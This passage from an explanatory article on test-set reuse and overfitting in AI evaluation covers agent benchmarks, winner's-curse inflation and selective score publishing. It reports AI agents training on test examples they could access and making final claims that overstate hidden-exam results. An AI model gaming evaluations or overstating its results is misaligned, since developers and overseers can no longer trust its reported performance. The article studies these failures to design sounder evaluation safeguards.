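In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, it did as well as or slightly better than explorers that saw exact scores. With such limited feedback, counting the possible histories gives a practical guarantee for the explorer's own models. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, counting the first model as one, the jth model to set a new best has C(49, j − 1) possible histories, or about 14 million for the seventh.

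With 5,000 test examples, the seventh model's score is within 4.7 points of its true value at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. A sharper bound for right-or-wrong answers gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification datasets, which had 5,000 to 50,000 test examples. The measured gaps between test and holdout scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points. The margins were narrow enough to show that the best models really were better than earlier ones.

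#### What the compression test can detect

The agents with direct access to the test examples often trained on them. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell short of the explorer at each of the 38 badly overfitted checkpoints, but at only six of the 64 others. This makes compression a promising check for cheating. It may be less sensitive to small errors that build up through scores, since these agents overfitted directly and some of their test sets had only a few hundred examples.

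The agents' training data is another difficulty. Arora and Zhang's expert must know nothing that came from the test set, but a language model was trained on years of papers about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The test and holdout sets for these benchmarks were two halves of the same standard evaluation set. If published methods had overfitted the whole set, scores on both halves would be inflated, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the overfitting. Bertran and colleagues recommend testing on datasets collected after the model's training ended.

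### What happens when agents search for longer?

MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, found that choosing each agent's final solution by its test score instead of its validation score would raise the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. That difference overstates the damage from overfitting, because choosing by test score also picks solutions that were lucky on the test set and would win more medals even if no solution had overfitted.

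Earlier agents also got worse when they searched for longer, which researchers had attributed to overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on 30 of the competitions. In one version, agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores. In the other, the system fixed the split in advance, hid the labels and calculated the scores. It used one hidden set to guide the search and another to choose the final solution.

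Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured the results by percentile rank, an agent's position on the competition's leaderboard. With self-reported scores, the average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With the fixed hidden sets, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Choosing the final solution by its score on the set that had guided the search worked almost as well as using the untouched set. They concluded that unreliable evaluation had caused the earlier decline, for example through lucky splits and bugs that produced perfect scores.

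The experiment is good evidence that a protected test set can stay reliable under moderate reuse, but weaker evidence about very long searches. On demanding tasks, an agent with one graphics processor tests only about 1 to 20 solutions a day, so eight agents running in parallel would test fewer than 500 in three days. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

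#### Refreshing an agent's own tests

Agents that choose their own tests often reuse them. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents write programs that play games, then scored the programs on a hidden exam. In 65 of 91 sessions with one dungeon game, the agent's final check used only game setups it had already tried. The agents' measurements during development were not consistently too high, but 18 of their 21 final claims exceeded the exam result.

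To test whether this reuse mattered, the researchers paused sessions and continued each one as two copies. One copy kept its old validation games and the other received new ones from the same distribution. Of the twelve pairs started with Claude Fable 5, nine were completed, and the copy with new games did better in all nine. The average gain was 12.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 20.1).

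Two other models showed no clear effect. Most Claude Opus 5 sessions already had perfect exam scores when they split, and some Sonnet 5 copies never used the validation games. The result for Fable 5 suggests that stale tests can overstate how good an agent's program is and also lead the agent to build a worse one. Since the agents also ran their own experiments, their situation was closer to reusing a validation set than an encrypted test set.

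### How much does reporting the winner inflate a score?

The best score among several tends to be too high, an effect called the "winner's curse". Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, using mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They tuned prompts for eleven language models with two search methods, then compared ways of reporting the result.

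The best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, which is the expected score of a rule that picks prompts at random and only slightly favors better ones. If two prompts scored 30% and 40%, the rule would pick the better one only 52.5% of the time. Some of the difference therefore comes from the best prompt really being better than the average one.

The same experiment also made a fairer comparison by repeatedly choosing the prompt that did best on one half of the examples and scoring it on the other half.

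| Subject and search method | Best score minus reference (points) | Held-out score minus reference (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

Choosing and scoring on the same examples therefore added at most about 0.7 to 0.9 points to the score. The true figure may be slightly lower, because choosing with half the examples sometimes picks a worse prompt. An error of that size still matters when a tuned prompt is only slightly better than the default.

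The same bias can make a later improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a team picks the best of several models on a test set, trains an update and compares it with the chosen model on the same examples. The chosen model's score is probably too high because the team selected it for that score, so the comparison is biased against the update. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) proved that a paired sign test keeps its normal limit on false approvals in this case.

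Reuse also saves work, because the team already has the old model's results. With 256 new model runs, it can compare the models on 256 reused examples but only 128 new ones, since each new example requires running both models. The proof requires the team to fix how it will update each candidate before seeing any scores, so the result doesn't cover a long series of adaptive changes. Chen and Li give an example in which the guarantee fails because the scores influence the choice of update.

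### Choosing which scores to publish

A company can also benefit from the winner's curse by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models have independent, normally distributed errors, the best score is about two standard errors too high on average.

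LMArena collects new votes for each model, so this problem can arise without a reused test set. On a fixed benchmark, the formula for models finished in advance applies if T includes the unpublished models. With 1,000 questions and 95% confidence, the tolerance is 4.3 points for one model and 5.9 for 27. Readers who see only the published score can't make this correction.

### Do the worst-case sizes waste labels?

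For ten submissions at a one-point tolerance, the regular meter needs a larger test set than models finished in advance would, and labelling the extra examples would take one person more than four working days. If development usually resembles the Kaggle competitions, most of that work is unnecessary. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on test set reuse make machine learning more reliable at all, and suggest that changes in the population may be a more pressing problem.

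But their evidence comes from people who knew that a private score would decide the winner, which gave them a reason not to chase the public score. An agent told to raise one number has no such reason unless its developers give it one. It can also try far more changes, and in Sun and colleagues' experiment, simply keeping the best score led to many false acceptances. Mild overfitting by people therefore doesn't show how often an automated search will find a weakness in a test set.

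The competitions show how much overfitting usually occurred, while the bounds limit how much can occur however developers respond to earlier scores. A team choosing between prompts may be content with the usual result, but a regulator approving a medical device has more reason to require a test set large enough for the guarantee.

The agent experiments suggest that restricting feedback is often a better first step than collecting more labels. Hiding the labels and calculating scores outside the agent's control improved long searches, and one-bit feedback did not make the agents' models worse. Both measures also limit what an attacker could learn, so they are useful even if developers behave badly.

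A team can also measure overfitting as Kaggle does, by keeping a second sample private until development ends. About 4,600 examples are enough to estimate the final model's gap to within two points at 95% confidence. If the team then uses that result to guide further development, later models can overfit to the second sample too.
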